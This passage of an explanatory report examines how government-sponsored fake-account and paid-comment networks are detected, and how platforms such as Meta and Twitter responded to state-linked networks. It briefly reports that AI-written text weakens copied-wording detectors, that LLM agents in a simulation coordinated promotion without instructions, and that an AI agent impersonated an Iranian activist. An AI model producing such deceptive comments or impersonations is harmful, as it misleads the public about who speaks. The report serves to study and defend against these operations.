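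Still, the co-tweeting rule was broad enough to count all 730 accounts in a connected group as suspects, although only 68 were on the court's list. Some of the others may have been unrelated accounts that automatically posted the same headlines.

### Why paid staff leave patterns

Keller and colleagues explain the copying with principal–agent theory, which economists use to study what happens when an employer can't fully observe a worker's effort. The agents had to report how many tweets they had sent and how many followers they had gained. Like troll-farm workers with quotas, they had good reason to post whatever was quickest, so they pasted the same text into many accounts.

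Supporters of a real grassroots movement also repeat one another, but their messages should spread from person to person over a longer time and change along the way, because the supporters don't all receive daily instructions from the same office.

In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (2022), Schoch, Keller and colleagues tested this idea on the South Korean campaign and on campaigns that Twitter had disclosed. They looked for accounts that posted the same message or retweeted the same tweet within a minute of each other. In the 33 campaigns with at least 50,000 tweets, this method identified 74 per cent of the accounts on average. For the Internet Research Agency's American campaign, it identified over 80 per cent and wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of ordinary users.

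The comparison was reasonably demanding because Schoch and colleagues used random samples of ordinary users from the target country who were about as active as the campaign's accounts. Users in some samples had also used the same hashtags at the same time. The researchers also looked at a genuine German campaign for COVID-19 vaccination, whose participants coordinated openly but co-tweeted and co-retweeted about as little as users in the random samples.

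But one vaccination campaign can't represent every grassroots movement. If a charity asked its supporters to post the same message at noon, they would produce a lot of co-tweeting without deceiving anyone.

The 74 per cent may also be too high, because Twitter could have used similar methods to find the accounts. Schoch and colleagues acknowledge this. Twitter keeps its exact methods secret so that operators can't get around them. But the South Korean names came from the agents themselves, and according to an earlier summary that GESIS republished, there are signs that Twitter had not been looking for co-tweeting as the researchers defined it.

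### What varied wording hides

Language models remove one cause of these patterns, because workers no longer have to spend time rewording messages. But a single client still chooses the subject and decides when the campaign starts, which also produces these patterns.

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how much difference this makes. They collected about 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran. They added AI-written campaigns about invented events to this data, without posting anything to Telegram, and tested whether standard detectors could identify the campaigns' channels.

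A detector for identical text identified copied campaigns perfectly but did no better than guessing when each channel used its own wording. A detector for simultaneous posting worked regardless of wording, but only if the channels posted together. Software that compares the meaning of posts, and so can match paraphrases and translations, performed best. It found every high-volume campaign, including those that mixed English and Russian.

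Low-volume campaigns were much harder to detect. The software still ranked their channels above most genuine ones, but at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. For the hardest campaign, a setting that caught 80 per cent of its channels also flagged about 17 per cent of the genuine ones. It wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the channels offering "alternative" geopolitical views, 2 per cent of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. The exact rates are unreliable because some of these groups were tiny, with only eight Israeli channels, but a plausible cause of the difference is that channels relaying the same news agencies look alike. A platform that relied on this detector alone would accuse some political communities much more often than others.

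Meta is more optimistic. Every network in the influence section of its August 2026 report used AI in some form, and the company says it found them all through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts. One of them, the Israel-based network, used an AI service to write comments that fitted the post above them. These cases show that AI-written text is not enough to hide a network, but the report covers only the networks Meta caught, so it doesn't show how many Meta missed.

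| Signal | Who can see it | What AI-written comments change |
|---|---|---|
| Bunched registrations | Mainly the platform | Nothing |
| Shared devices and connections | The platform | Nothing |
| Posting hours | Anyone | Nothing while staff do the posting; less useful if software runs the accounts |
| Copied wording | Anyone | Much less useful |
| Shared links | Anyone | Little, if the campaign still promotes the same pages |
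| Similar meaning | Anyone with suitable software | Still useful for busy campaigns, unreliable for quiet ones |
| Account history | Partly public | A model can write a persona's old posts but can't change when the account opened |

Only platforms can see most of the signals that AI affects least. Outside researchers have relied heavily on copied wording, and they now have less of it to work with. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, say that platforms are also making it harder for outsiders to get data about accounts beyond the text they post. If both trends continue, the public will depend even more on platforms to identify who is behind coordinated accounts.

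### Recognising AI text in a short comment

Another approach is to ignore the network and test whether a machine wrote the comment. Schroeder warns that style alone may no longer be enough to identify AI text in many ordinary settings, and comments are even harder to test because they are short.

In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) tested three detectors on human-written encyclopedia entries, news and product reviews, and on text from two open-weight models. They set each detector to wrongly flag about 5 per cent of human texts. The best one, Binoculars, compares how predictable a text is to two language models. It caught 59 per cent of AI texts at 200 tokens (about 150 words), but only 11 per cent at 10 tokens (seven or eight words). At 10 tokens, another detector flagged human texts slightly more often than AI ones.

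Length matters because these detectors average weak evidence from each word. The average of a few words varies a lot by chance, so more human texts end up on the wrong side of the threshold. If the typical human score stays the same at every length, the share of human texts wrongly flagged is

1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

where n₀ is the length at which someone set the threshold, n is the length of the new text, z is how far the threshold lies above the human average in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, z is about 2.33. On a text a quarter as long, the formula gives 12 per cent.

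Real detectors can do even worse. When Janga and Zhan set the threshold for the Binoculars detector on 200-token texts and applied it to 10-token ones, the detector wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the human texts. Someone who tested it on long articles and then used it on comments might accuse nearly a third of the honest commenters. The other two detectors flagged hardly anything. Janga and Zhan suggest that detectors should be able to return "not enough text". If a detector had to catch 80 per cent of AI texts before returning a result, none of the three would have returned one at any length they tested.

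Detectors of AI-written comments work much better when they are trained on realistic examples. Trokhymovych and colleagues had two open-weight models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in existing discussions, then used the resulting comments to train detectors in 17 languages. The best detector reached an AUC of 0.97 on new users from the same data, while existing detectors scored no more than 0.70. It still scored 0.92 on messages under 50 characters.

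Detection was much worse on messages from real AI-run Twitter accounts, where the best of the new detectors scored only 0.72. Researchers had identified the accounts from messages revealing that they were bots, so these accounts were among the easier ones to catch. The same detectors also scored lower in Chinese, at about 0.7, and were not tested in Malay. Both gaps matter for detecting comments from governments that target their own citizens in these languages.

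Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko of the National Research Council Canada found a similar gap between the laboratory and the field. For *When Detection Fails* (2025), they generated about 505,000 posts on 11 controversial subjects. A detector could be up to 99 per cent accurate under the assumptions researchers usually make, but accuracy fell sharply under the more realistic assumption that the defender had no access to the model that wrote the posts. Human readers were right about the hardest posts 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

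### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a good detector wrongly flags many comments when paid-for AI text is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of comments are paid-for AI text, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of other comments. Out of 10,000 comments, 100 are paid for, and the detector flags 90 of those. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 flagged comments, or about 15 per cent, are paid for.

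A detection rate of 90 per cent is generous for short text. The table repeats the calculation with Janga and Zhan's results for Binoculars.

| Length of comment | AI texts caught | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 11% | 2% |
| 50 tokens | 22% | 4% |
| 100 tokens | 29% | 6% |
| 200 tokens | 59% | 11% |
| Hypothetical detector | 90% | 15% |

Every row is based on the assumption that 1 per cent of comments are paid-for AI text and that the detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others.

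Checking several comments from each account seems to solve the problem. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accounts post only paid-for AI text, and the hypothetical detector checks three comments from each account. If its errors are independent, it flags all three comments for 73 of the paid accounts. It does the same for only about one in 8,000 honest accounts (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05), or roughly one of the 9,900 in this group. About 98 per cent of the accounts with three flags are therefore paid ones.

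When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of all of an account's messages, the AUC of their best detector on real Twitter bots rose from 0.72 to 0.99. With 20 messages per account, it was about 0.97.

But the errors are not independent for honest people who always write with AI. Someone who uses a chatbot to correct their English will trigger the detector repeatedly. In the extreme case, all the false alarms come from the same 5 per cent of honest accounts, which the detector flags every time. Requiring three flags then picks out 73 paid accounts and 495 honest ones. The chance that a flagged account is paid falls from 98 per cent to 13 per cent, which makes checking three comments slightly worse than checking one.

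The published tests provide little evidence about how the detector treats honest people who write their comments with a chatbot. The Reddit comments that Trokhymovych and colleagues used as human examples date from before late 2018, when hardly anyone could have written them with a chatbot. The detector may separate AI text from human writing of that period very well and still do poorly at identifying dishonest commenters in 2026.

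Coordination between accounts can be better evidence than the text of their comments. If 1 per cent of accounts belong to a campaign, a method with the results that Schoch and colleagues reported for the Internet Research Agency would be right about 45 per cent of the accounts it flagged, three times the share for the hypothetical text detector. That is still only enough to justify investigating an account, not banning it. The reported results are also limited to a campaign whose staff copied and pasted text.

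### When ordinary accounts use AI too

Widespread use of AI could also make honest accounts look coordinated. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated version of their Telegram channels, in which one language model wrote the posts for both the campaign and about 100 ordinary channels. The detector that compares meaning had been perfect on comparable campaigns in the real data, but its AUC in the simulation was about 0.6. To catch 80 per cent of the campaign's channels, it had to flag more than half of the ordinary ones.

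The main reason was that the simulated channels all sounded alike. By the detector's measure, a typical simulated channel was about 40 times more similar to its neighbours than a typical real channel. The campaign's channels also posted far more ordinary material in the simulation, which made them harder to spot. This is an extreme case, because real people use different models and many use none.

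In the simulation, when ordinary channels could see the campaign's posts, some began repeating its claims in their own words, and the detector flagged many of these channels too. This problem doesn't depend on everyone using the same model. On a real platform, people persuaded by a campaign could be among those most likely to lose their accounts for supposedly belonging to it.

Coordination among AI agents may not require instructions. In the simulation in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), agents settled on the same content and promoted it together without communicating or following explicit guidelines. This could help investigators, who might detect a swarm even if its operator never told the agents to act together. But the South Korean work relies on treating similar behaviour as evidence of central orders, and that inference is weaker if agents can coordinate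 without such orders.

Banning accounts for using AI is therefore different from banning them for astroturfing. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their detector for automated bans, and Janga and Zhan advise against basing any decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone. Even a perfect AI detector would not reliably identify astroturfing. It would miss all 43,757 posts by the government employees in Zhanggong, who wrote their comments themselves, and it would flag a student who asked a chatbot to tidy up a sincere complaint about the buses.

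## What platforms did when a government was behind the accounts

Once investigators have linked a network to a government, people at the platform must still decide what to remove and whom to name. The government they name may be able to block the service or prosecute the company's local staff. In several documented cases, the company took about a year to act.

### The rules for a takedown

Facebook's response to a network depended on how its staff classified it. *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019) set out the levels of classification.

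| What investigators found | What Facebook would do | When it would tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| Spam or fake engagement without a core use of fake accounts | Warn, restrict, down-rank or remove | No commitment |
| A domestic campaign with no government behind it, built on fake accounts | Remove every account, Page and group directly involved | In a regular report, or at once in urgent cases |
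| A campaign by a government or a foreign actor | Also remove everything else belonging to the people and organisations behind it | At the time of removal |

Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, singled out governments that target their own citizens, because they can combine deception with state power.

Read literally, the strictest rule would have required Meta to remove the US military's official Pages when it removed a network linked to the military in 2022, but those Pages stayed up. Meta had attributed the network to "individuals associated with" the military, not to the military itself, and such wording allows the company to be lenient. The wording is also readers' only clue to how sure Meta is, because Meta rarely publishes the evidence linking a network to its sponsor.

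In December 2025, Meta said it was simplifying its rules on inauthentic behavior, partly so that genuine communities could stay online when an operation had infiltrated them. The current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, still has a separate clause on foreign interference, but an undated entry in its change log shows that Meta deleted the matching clause on government interference. The general rule still applies to governments, but operations by a government against its own citizens, which make up most of the documented cases, no longer have their own category.

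### Pages that posed as people

Facebook allowed each person one account, under their real name, but one account could run any number of Pages. Pages are meant for organisations and public figures but can like and comment much as a person can. So an operator could give a Page a human name and face and pass it off as a person, without opening a fake account.

Facebook's takedown figures show that some operators relied heavily on Pages. In Honduras, it removed 1,488 Pages and 181 accounts, or about eight Pages for every account. In Azerbaijan, it removed 13 Pages for every account. By contrast, the Malaysian network that Meta linked to the police had more than three accounts for every Page.

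Facebook's change log includes a version, apparently from October 2019, that already banned using Pages to mislead people about who was behind them or how popular something was. The Canary, a British news site, therefore overstated slightly when it reported that Facebook had no policy against fake Pages. But Facebook's tougher penalties applied only where fake accounts were central to an operation. A network of fake Pages run from a few real accounts could be classed as spam, for which a warning might be enough. Gleicher (2020), in *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, acknowledged grey areas between acceptable and deceptive behaviour.

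The current definition refers to "false identities" instead of fake accounts, which seems to close the gap. The same revision also deleted the ban on misleading people about the popularity of content. A president's staff who used fake Pages to give him likes would still break the rule on false identities, but the policy no longer mentions the purpose of such a scheme.

### Honduras

Sophie Zhang found such a scheme in 2018. She was a junior data scientist on Facebook's fake engagement team, which dealt mostly with spam, and she looked for political cases in her spare time. Honduras stood out for its amount of fake activity. The Guardian, which published her account in April 2021, reported that 59,100 users had liked posts by President Juan Orlando Hernández over six weeks in the summer of 2018, and that about 46,500 of those users were fake. Many were Pages with human names, profile pictures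 and job titles, according to The Manila Times (2021). The likes made him look popular and may also have led Facebook's ranking software to show his posts to more people.

Zhang told Ortutay (2021), in *Facebook whistleblower*, that an employee of the president was running the operation "quite openly".

She took the case to her manager, the threat intelligence team and several of the teams responsible for preventing abuse. She said they all agreed that it was bad, but not on whose job it was to handle it. She also briefed Guy Rosen, the vice-president in charge of that work. According to her testimony in the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill's *Consideration of governments draft Online Safety Bill* (2021), it took nine months for an investigation to start and eleven and a half months for the network to be removed.

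Facebook announced the removal in July 2019 and said it had found links to people managing social media for the Honduran government. Zhang told the British committee that the network "returned immediately afterwards". In the memo she posted on her last day at Facebook, she said it returned after two weeks and described a game of whack-a-mole with the operators. Twitter found a separate Honduran network in 2020.

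### Azerbaijan

In August 2019 Zhang found a more aggressive network in Azerbaijan, where thousands of Pages were posting hostile comments under the posts of opposition politicians and the country's few independent news outlets. Zhang's memo accused the ruling party of using the Pages to harass the opposition "en masse", according to Global Voices' *How Azerbaijan's government abused Facebook's loopholes* (2021).

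The Guardian put the output at about 2.1 million comments in 90 days. Typing them all would have taken about 160 people working weekdays, each writing the 200 comments a day that Russian managers demanded.

Facebook removed the network in October 2020, some 14 months after Zhang reported it and a month after firing her. It linked the network to the ruling party's youth branch. That doesn't show that a public body paid for the comments, although party and state are hard to separate in Azerbaijan, which one party has run since the 1990s. But by March 2021 fake Pages were again flooding an independent outlet with comments, according to Azerbaijan Internet Watch's *Facebook looks the other way when it comes to Azerbaijan and others*.

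### Facebook's reply

Ortutay reported that Facebook did not dispute the facts of Zhang's story but played down their importance. Rosen wrote in 2020 that Zhang was describing fake likes, which the company routinely removed and did not count among the most urgent threats. A spokesperson said Facebook investigated each issue carefully before acting or making public claims. In 2021 the company said it had specialised teams for this work and had taken down more than 150 networks, about half of them domestic.

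A company does need evidence before it accuses a president's office, since a wrong accusation will make it less credible next time, and tracing a network to its operators takes skilled staff. But the need for evidence doesn't explain the Honduran delay well, because by Zhang's account nine of the eleven and a half months passed before anyone began to investigate. Rosen's description also doesn't fit Azerbaijan, where Pages were used to post millions of comments.

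The 150 takedowns show that Facebook acted against domestic networks, but not how quickly or in which countries. Zhang said that most takedowns in small countries followed complaints from outsiders such as opposition groups, charities, reporters or the CIA. In Honduras, nobody outside the company was complaining. This is a reason for caution about Meta's running totals of networks by country of origin, which in August 2026 stood at 53 for Russia, 41 for Iran and 14 for China. These countries may well be the most active, but they are also among those that outsiders watch most closely.

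Facebook had fired Zhang for poor performance, and she had reason to resent the company. She told Ortutay that she had been underperforming at her official job. Still, Facebook's announcements confirm that both networks existed and roughly who ran them. Her explanation of the delays is harder to check. She told the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill that the people who decided how to enforce the rules were also responsible for good relations with politicians. Networks with no direct tie to a politician were often easier to remove, so a leader was safer running one openly. But she was guessing when she said that politics had slowed the Honduran case, and a shortage of staff could also explain much of the delay.

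### The Indian army's network

The evidence of political pressure is stronger in India. In September 2023, The Washington Post reported that Facebook investigators had found hundreds of fake accounts praising the Indian army's crackdown in Kashmir and accusing Kashmiri journalists of separatism and sedition. They traced the accounts to the army's Chinar Corps, based in the Kashmir Valley.

The investigators' American supervisor wanted to remove the network. Executives in Delhi objected that this would antagonise a sovereign government over its actions in territory it controlled. They wanted to consult local lawyers and feared they could go to prison for treason. The accounts stayed up for another year, until more senior executives ordered their removal. Facebook never announced the removal, although it had promised in its 2019 rules to announce any government operation immediately.

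The fear of prison had some basis. Since 2021 India has required large platforms to appoint a compliance officer who lives in the country and can be prosecuted if the company breaks the rules. India also asks Meta for more user data than any other government does, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), so the company has to deal with Indian officials constantly.

Twitter was more open. In 2022 it suspended 1,198 accounts that tweeted about India and Pakistan and gave the data to the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group. The Stanford researchers did not say who ran the network, but they noted that its posts often mentioned the Chinar Corps and suited the corps' aims. So the public could read about what appears to be the same operation a year before the Post explained what had happened inside Facebook.

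### The US military's accounts

American companies were also hesitant to act against their own government. In July 2017 an official at US Central Command, which runs military operations in the Middle East, sent Twitter a list of 52 Arabic-language accounts that the command used to amplify messages and asked for special treatment. The Intercept reported in December 2022 that Twitter put them on an internal "whitelist" that protected them from its spam and abuse filters. Some of the accounts later hid their connection to the military. A former Twitter employee told The Intercept that the Pentagon had led the company to expect otherwise.

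By 2020, Twitter executives were discussing covert military accounts in internal emails, and one lawyer suggested that the Pentagon might want to classify its activity to avoid embarrassment. Many of the accounts were still active in 2022. The emails became public because Twitter's new owner, Elon Musk, gave selected journalists access to company records. Musk had an interest in making the previous management look bad, so the selection of emails may be unfair, but their contents are specific.

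In the summer of 2020, Facebook executives warned Pentagon officials that the military's fake accounts were easy to find and broke the platform's rules, according to Reuters. The military replied that many of the accounts served counterterrorism and asked Facebook to leave them up. It promised to stop spreading propaganda about COVID-19, and some of the accounts stayed up. According to The Washington Post, Facebook also warned that if its own staff could spot the accounts, so could America's adversaries.

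The COVID-19 campaign continued elsewhere until mid-2021. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched descriptions from former military officials, most of them posing as Filipinos and disparaging China's vaccine. A senior defence official acknowledged the campaign to Reuters in 2024, one of the very few times a government has admitted to such work.

The public first learned of the wider operation in August 2022, when Stanford and the research company Graphika published a study of accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed. The study didn't name the military. Meta named it that November, over two years after its executives had raised the matter with the Pentagon. The accounts had done little for their sponsor; their average tweet received about half a like.

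The Pentagon did not have to threaten anyone with prison to get a private warning and a chance to explain. No platform is known to have offered the Internet Research Agency either one.

### The Pakistani military's network in 2025

Meta's most recent clear attribution to a government body came late in 2025, when it removed 23 Facebook accounts, eight Pages and 14 Instagram accounts and attributed them to Inter-Services Public Relations, the Pakistani military's media wing. The operators posed as journalists and activists from Balochistan, a province with a long-running separatist insurgency. They gave the accounts Balochi names and stolen photographs of people in regional dress, posted admiringly about Balochi culture, and used the accounts to promote national unity and the central government.

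According to Meta, the operators used AI at nearly every stage. It helped them choose targets and write posts and comments in several languages, including English and Urdu. They also generated realistic videos of nonexistent journalists and used them in interviews on the network's Pages. They appeared to post AI-written comments on their own Pages and under other people's posts. Meta remarked on the "clean, consistent prose".

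About 64,000 accounts followed the Pages and 5,000 followed the Instagram accounts, but Meta didn't report how many of them were real or how many people saw the comments. The investigation began with a tip from another company, which supports Zhang's point about outside complaints but doesn't show whether Meta would have found the network without it.

Meta published the case on 11 March 2026, at least ten weeks and possibly more than five months after the removal. Under the 2019 rules, it would have announced the removal the same day. Meta named the military in the report, but its shorter summary published eight days later, *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), mentions only "a domestic Pakistani network". By contrast, in August Meta gave a news outlet the story of an Iranian network in advance (Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026)). That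 network targeted Americans, so it was likely to get more attention in the United States.

Meta had already linked a network to employees of the same media wing in April 2019, but the exposure evidently didn't deter the military. Meta still works with the Pakistani state, and its August 2026 report describes exchanging information with the authorities to combat terrorism.

| Network | When platform staff knew | When the accounts came down | How the public learned | Whom the platform named |
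|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honduras | August 2018 | July 2019 | Facebook announcement | People managing the government's social media |
| Azerbaijan | August 2019 | October 2020 | Facebook announcement | Ruling party's youth branch |
| Indian army | About 2020 | About a year later | The Washington Post, 2023 | Nobody |
| US military | Summer 2020 at the latest | Some by 2020, others in 2022 | Outside researchers, then Meta | Individuals associated with the military |
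| Pakistani military | Not published | Late 2025 | Meta report, March 2026 | The military's media wing |

### What came back after removal

Other operators also return. Meta concluded in its August 2026 report that disruption displaces threats and "rarely eliminates them". The Russian campaign Doppelganger stopped advertising on Meta's services in late January 2026, then came back in March with a new target, Hungary.

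A takedown can make an operation less effective even if its operators return. In late 2025 Meta removed 294 Instagram accounts and a few Facebook accounts and Pages run from Iran. The operators had built detailed personas, including an American political scientist and an Albanian cartoonist. When they returned, they mostly gave up on personas and original posts and used their new accounts almost entirely for commenting. Meta's software caught some of these accounts and its investigators removed the rest. The operators apparently chose comments because they are the easiest thing to produce quickly, and language models have made them even easier to produce.

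### What outsiders can still see

Twitter used to publish tweets from government campaigns, which let anyone check its work. In October 2018 it released more than 10 million tweets from Russian and Iranian operations, and by the end of 2021 its archive held over 200 million tweets from campaigns in 17 countries. Schoch and colleagues relied on these disclosures to test coordination signals on 33 campaigns. In 2022 Twitter began giving new data, including data on the Kashmir accounts, only to approved researchers. Musk bought the company that October, most of the staff who ran the programme left, and the disclosures stopped. In 2023 the company ended free access to the data feed that researchers had used to collect tweets.

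Meta never had an equally open archive. It gives vetted researchers access to posts from the networks it removes and publishes technical details, such as web addresses, for anyone to use. In August 2024 it closed CrowdTangle, a tool journalists and researchers had used to see which public posts were spreading. Academics and non-profit researchers can apply to use its replacement, but most news organisations can't.

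Meta also publishes less often. Its list of threat disruptions has three entries for 2025, down from 18 for 2020, when it reported monthly and announced some cases separately. Later reports cover several networks each, so the number of entries is not the number of takedowns. But a monthly report could reach voters before an election when a half-yearly one would come too late.

Meta gave two reasons for moving to half-yearly reports. In its December 2025 threat report, it said the new format would allow deeper analysis. In that month's integrity summary, it said it was aligning its publications with reports required by the EU's Digital Services Act. If the second reason is the real one, a law meant to increase transparency prompted Meta to report less often, although the law does not require this.

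Meta says it aims to report comprehensively on the influence networks it disrupts. In its March 2026 report, it promises summaries of six cases besides the two it covers in depth, but includes only four. This may be an editing mistake, but outsiders have no list of cases to check the report against.

X, formerly Twitter, became more open in one respect in November 2025, when it began showing users the country or region where an account is based and how often the account has changed its name. Within days, users found popular accounts that posed as American patriots but were apparently based in Africa, South Asia or eastern Europe.

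The display is little use against a government that targets its own citizens, because an accurate label on the Malaysian, Azerbaijani or Pakistani accounts would have shown the country they claimed to be from. Foreign operators can try to disguise their location. The Iranian network that Meta removed in August connected only through American and Canadian addresses. X shows a warning when it suspects this, but it can't catch every case.

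### When the sponsor licenses the platform

Malaysia shows how the conflict of interest could be written into law. Since January 2025 it has required a licence for any social media or messaging service with at least eight million users in the country, or nearly a quarter of the population. Some companies were slow to apply, and since January 2026 the law has automatically treated services above that size as licensed and subject to a licensee's duties. The regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, works under the communications minister.

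The government says it needs licensing to fight scams, cyberbullying and sexual crimes against children. These are real problems, and a licence gives officials some power over foreign companies that might otherwise ignore them. The same powers could also help people harassed by fake accounts.

But if Meta again found signs that the Malaysian police were running fake accounts, it would be accusing one part of the government while another supervised its licence. Even without a threat from any official, an executive in Kuala Lumpur could raise the same objections as the executives in Delhi, and outsiders would probably never hear about it.

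Nobody has shown that this has happened in Malaysia. Meta published its finding about the police in 2022, before licensing existed, and there has been no comparable case since. Anthropic exposed the Malaysian election platform in 2026, but it was reporting misuse of a chatbot, not accounts on a social network it ran. The Turkish firm selling that platform had sought a contract with the regulator.

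Besides licensing, governments can use local law to press platforms to restrict content. In the first half of 2023, Meta restricted about 3,100 posts and Pages in Malaysia over alleged breaches of local law, six times as many as in the previous half-year, Reuters reported. Indonesian rules have led Meta to block far more content automatically, and these blocks make up much of the 84.6 million restrictions it reported worldwide for the second half of 2024.

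Zhang proposed that large platforms separate the staff who enforce the rules from those who deal with governments, as newspapers separate editors from advertising sales. This could have helped in Delhi, where the investigators already had their evidence. It would not protect local employees from arrest, so a company might also need to make enforcement decisions in another country.

### The European Union's rules

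The EU's Digital Services Act reduces this conflict by making the European Commission the main supervisor of the largest platforms, so a national government that ran fake accounts would not be the main judge of how a platform dealt with them. The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate from fake accounts and automated manipulation, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover.

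The law doesn't require a platform to announce each government network it finds or to name the sponsor. Platforms also write their own risk assessments. Zhang warned the British committee that under a similar plan, a company that doesn't look for a problem has less to report. She suggested that the regulator post banned material in a controlled test and measure how much each platform caught. A regulator could test how well platforms detect paid commenting the same way, by running a small network of fake accounts and seeing how long it survived.

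The Commission has opened several cases about manipulation. In December 2023 it began investigating X, including the platform's defences against manipulation. In April 2024 it opened a case against Meta over disinformation campaigns and coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and questioned the company's plan to close CrowdTangle before the European elections. In December 2024 it began investigating TikTok after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election amid allegations of a coordinated campaign on the platform.

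By the end of 2025, none of these cases had led to a fine for failing to stop a manipulation network. The Commission issued its first fine under the law in December 2025, charging X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstructing researchers. About €40 million of that was for the obstruction. In October 2025, the Commission had also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data.

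Researcher access may be the most useful part of the law for exposing paid commenters. Since late October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request data that platforms don't publish. In principle, this could include data on which accounts share devices and connections, the signals that AI-written text does least to hide. Platforms can ask for a request to be changed if it would endanger security or trade secrets, and they may well argue that revealing these signals would help operators avoid detection.

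The right also covers only research into risks within the EU, so a researcher who wanted Meta's data on the Malaysian police accounts would have to show that the accounts posed a risk to Europeans. Zhang thought it highly unlikely that Honduras or Azerbaijan would pass a law making Facebook remove their own governments' networks, and European law doesn't fill that gap.

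## What governments must disclose, and what AI labels add

A platform can remove a government's fake accounts but can't make the government disclose who ran them. In the documented covert cases, readers learned about the sponsor from a leak, a court, a journalist, a platform or a model provider, often years later.

Disclosure laws could in principle change this. Some require people to reveal who paid for a message, and others require them to reveal whether a machine wrote it, but few apply to a government addressing its own citizens.

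### One comment with three possible labels

Suppose this comment appears under a Malaysian news story: "Our street feels much safer since the new patrols started. Thank you to our police." Suppose also that a police office ordered the comment, a language model wrote it, an officer approved it, and someone posted it from a fake account in Kuala Lumpur.

| Label | What a reader would learn | What a reader still wouldn't know |
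|---|---|---|
| Sponsor disclosure: "Ordered by the police" | The police are praising themselves | Whether a person or a machine wrote the comment |
| AI label: "Written with AI" | A model produced the words | Who ordered the comment and whether any resident agrees with it |
| Account location: "Based in Malaysia" | The account is probably in the country it claims | Who runs the account and for whom |

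Only disclosing the sponsor would correct the reader's mistake about who is behind a comment. An AI label, like an AI detector, would flag a sincere resident's comment written with a chatbot and miss one that a government officer typed by hand. A location display like X's might even make the officer's comment more believable.

An AI label is more useful when the reader is in a conversation. When an AI agent impersonated an Iranian activist on Telegram, the activist's contacts would have wanted to know that they were talking to software.

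### The American ban on covert propaganda

US spending laws forbid federal agencies from using public money for "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" unless Congress has authorised it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, interprets this as banning messages that hide an agency's role from their intended audience.

It applied the ban to social media in a case about the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 2014 the EPA wanted public support for a rule protecting streams and wetlands, so it wrote a short message and asked people to sign up on Thunderclap, a website that posted the same text from many accounts at once. The message began "Clean water is important to me" and expressed support for the EPA's efforts. On 29 September it appeared on 980 accounts, and Thunderclap estimated that it could have reached 1.8 million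 people.

GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency--Application of Publicity or Propaganda and Anti-Lobbying Provisions* (2015) found that the EPA's message was covert propaganda. The 980 supporters who shared it knew who had written it, but the friends and followers it was meant for did not. The EPA argued that it had run the campaign openly and that the message mentioned the agency and linked to its website. GAO replied that the EPA had disguised its authorship by writing about itself in the third person.

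It made no difference that the supporters were volunteers who presumably agreed with the message. GAO had taken the same view in 2005 of a contract for favourable commentary on an education law, even though the commentator believed what he said. By that standard, having sincere volunteers would not excuse an operation like Cyber Front Z.

Complying is easy. In a parallel campaign, the EPA offered people ready-made tweets that ended with its Twitter handle, and GAO had no objection.

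Unusually, this ban binds the government that wrote it, but enforcement is weak. GAO examined the EPA's campaign at the request of a Senate committee chairman and published its decision more than 14 months after the posts appeared. GAO can tell an agency to report an unlawful expense but can't fine anybody, and the EPA had not recorded how much staff time the campaign took. *A Fish Out of Water*, a law review note, reports that the EPA maintained it had broken no law, and calls GAO's approach inadequate for social media. The ban also applies only within the United States, so it did not cover the Pentagon's fake accounts posing as Filipinos.

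### Registering foreign agents

Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938, when it was worried about Nazi propaganda. The act covers people and firms in the United States who do political or publicity work for foreign governments or other foreign clients. They must register with the Justice Department within 10 days of agreeing to the work and file copies of what they distribute within 48 hours, according to Kelley Drye's *Overview of the U.S. Foreign Agents Registration Act*. They must also put a conspicuous statement on the material, so readers as well as officials should learn who the client is.

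FARA places these duties on the agent, not on the foreign government. It doesn't apply to US government agencies, and an office in St Petersburg can ignore it.

The Justice Department enforces the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), but how actively it does so has varied. In February 2025 Pam Bondi, then attorney general, limited criminal charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage and disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force. In *The Foreign Agents Registration Act*, Danilewitz, Chakravarty and colleagues call the "de-emphasis" of enforcement the theme of 2025. But in *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*, Cohen, Petersen and Burbage read recent cases as a sign that enforcement is becoming more aggressive.

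It is also unclear how the rules apply to social media posts. Lawyers at a 2025 conference said influencers had no clear guidance, according to Arnold & Porter's *The FARA Bar Meets for ACI's 7th National Forum on FARA* (2025). Covington's *DOJ Signals it will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is considering a final rule that would clarify the labelling of digital media, but has set no date for it.

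### Singapore's minister decides

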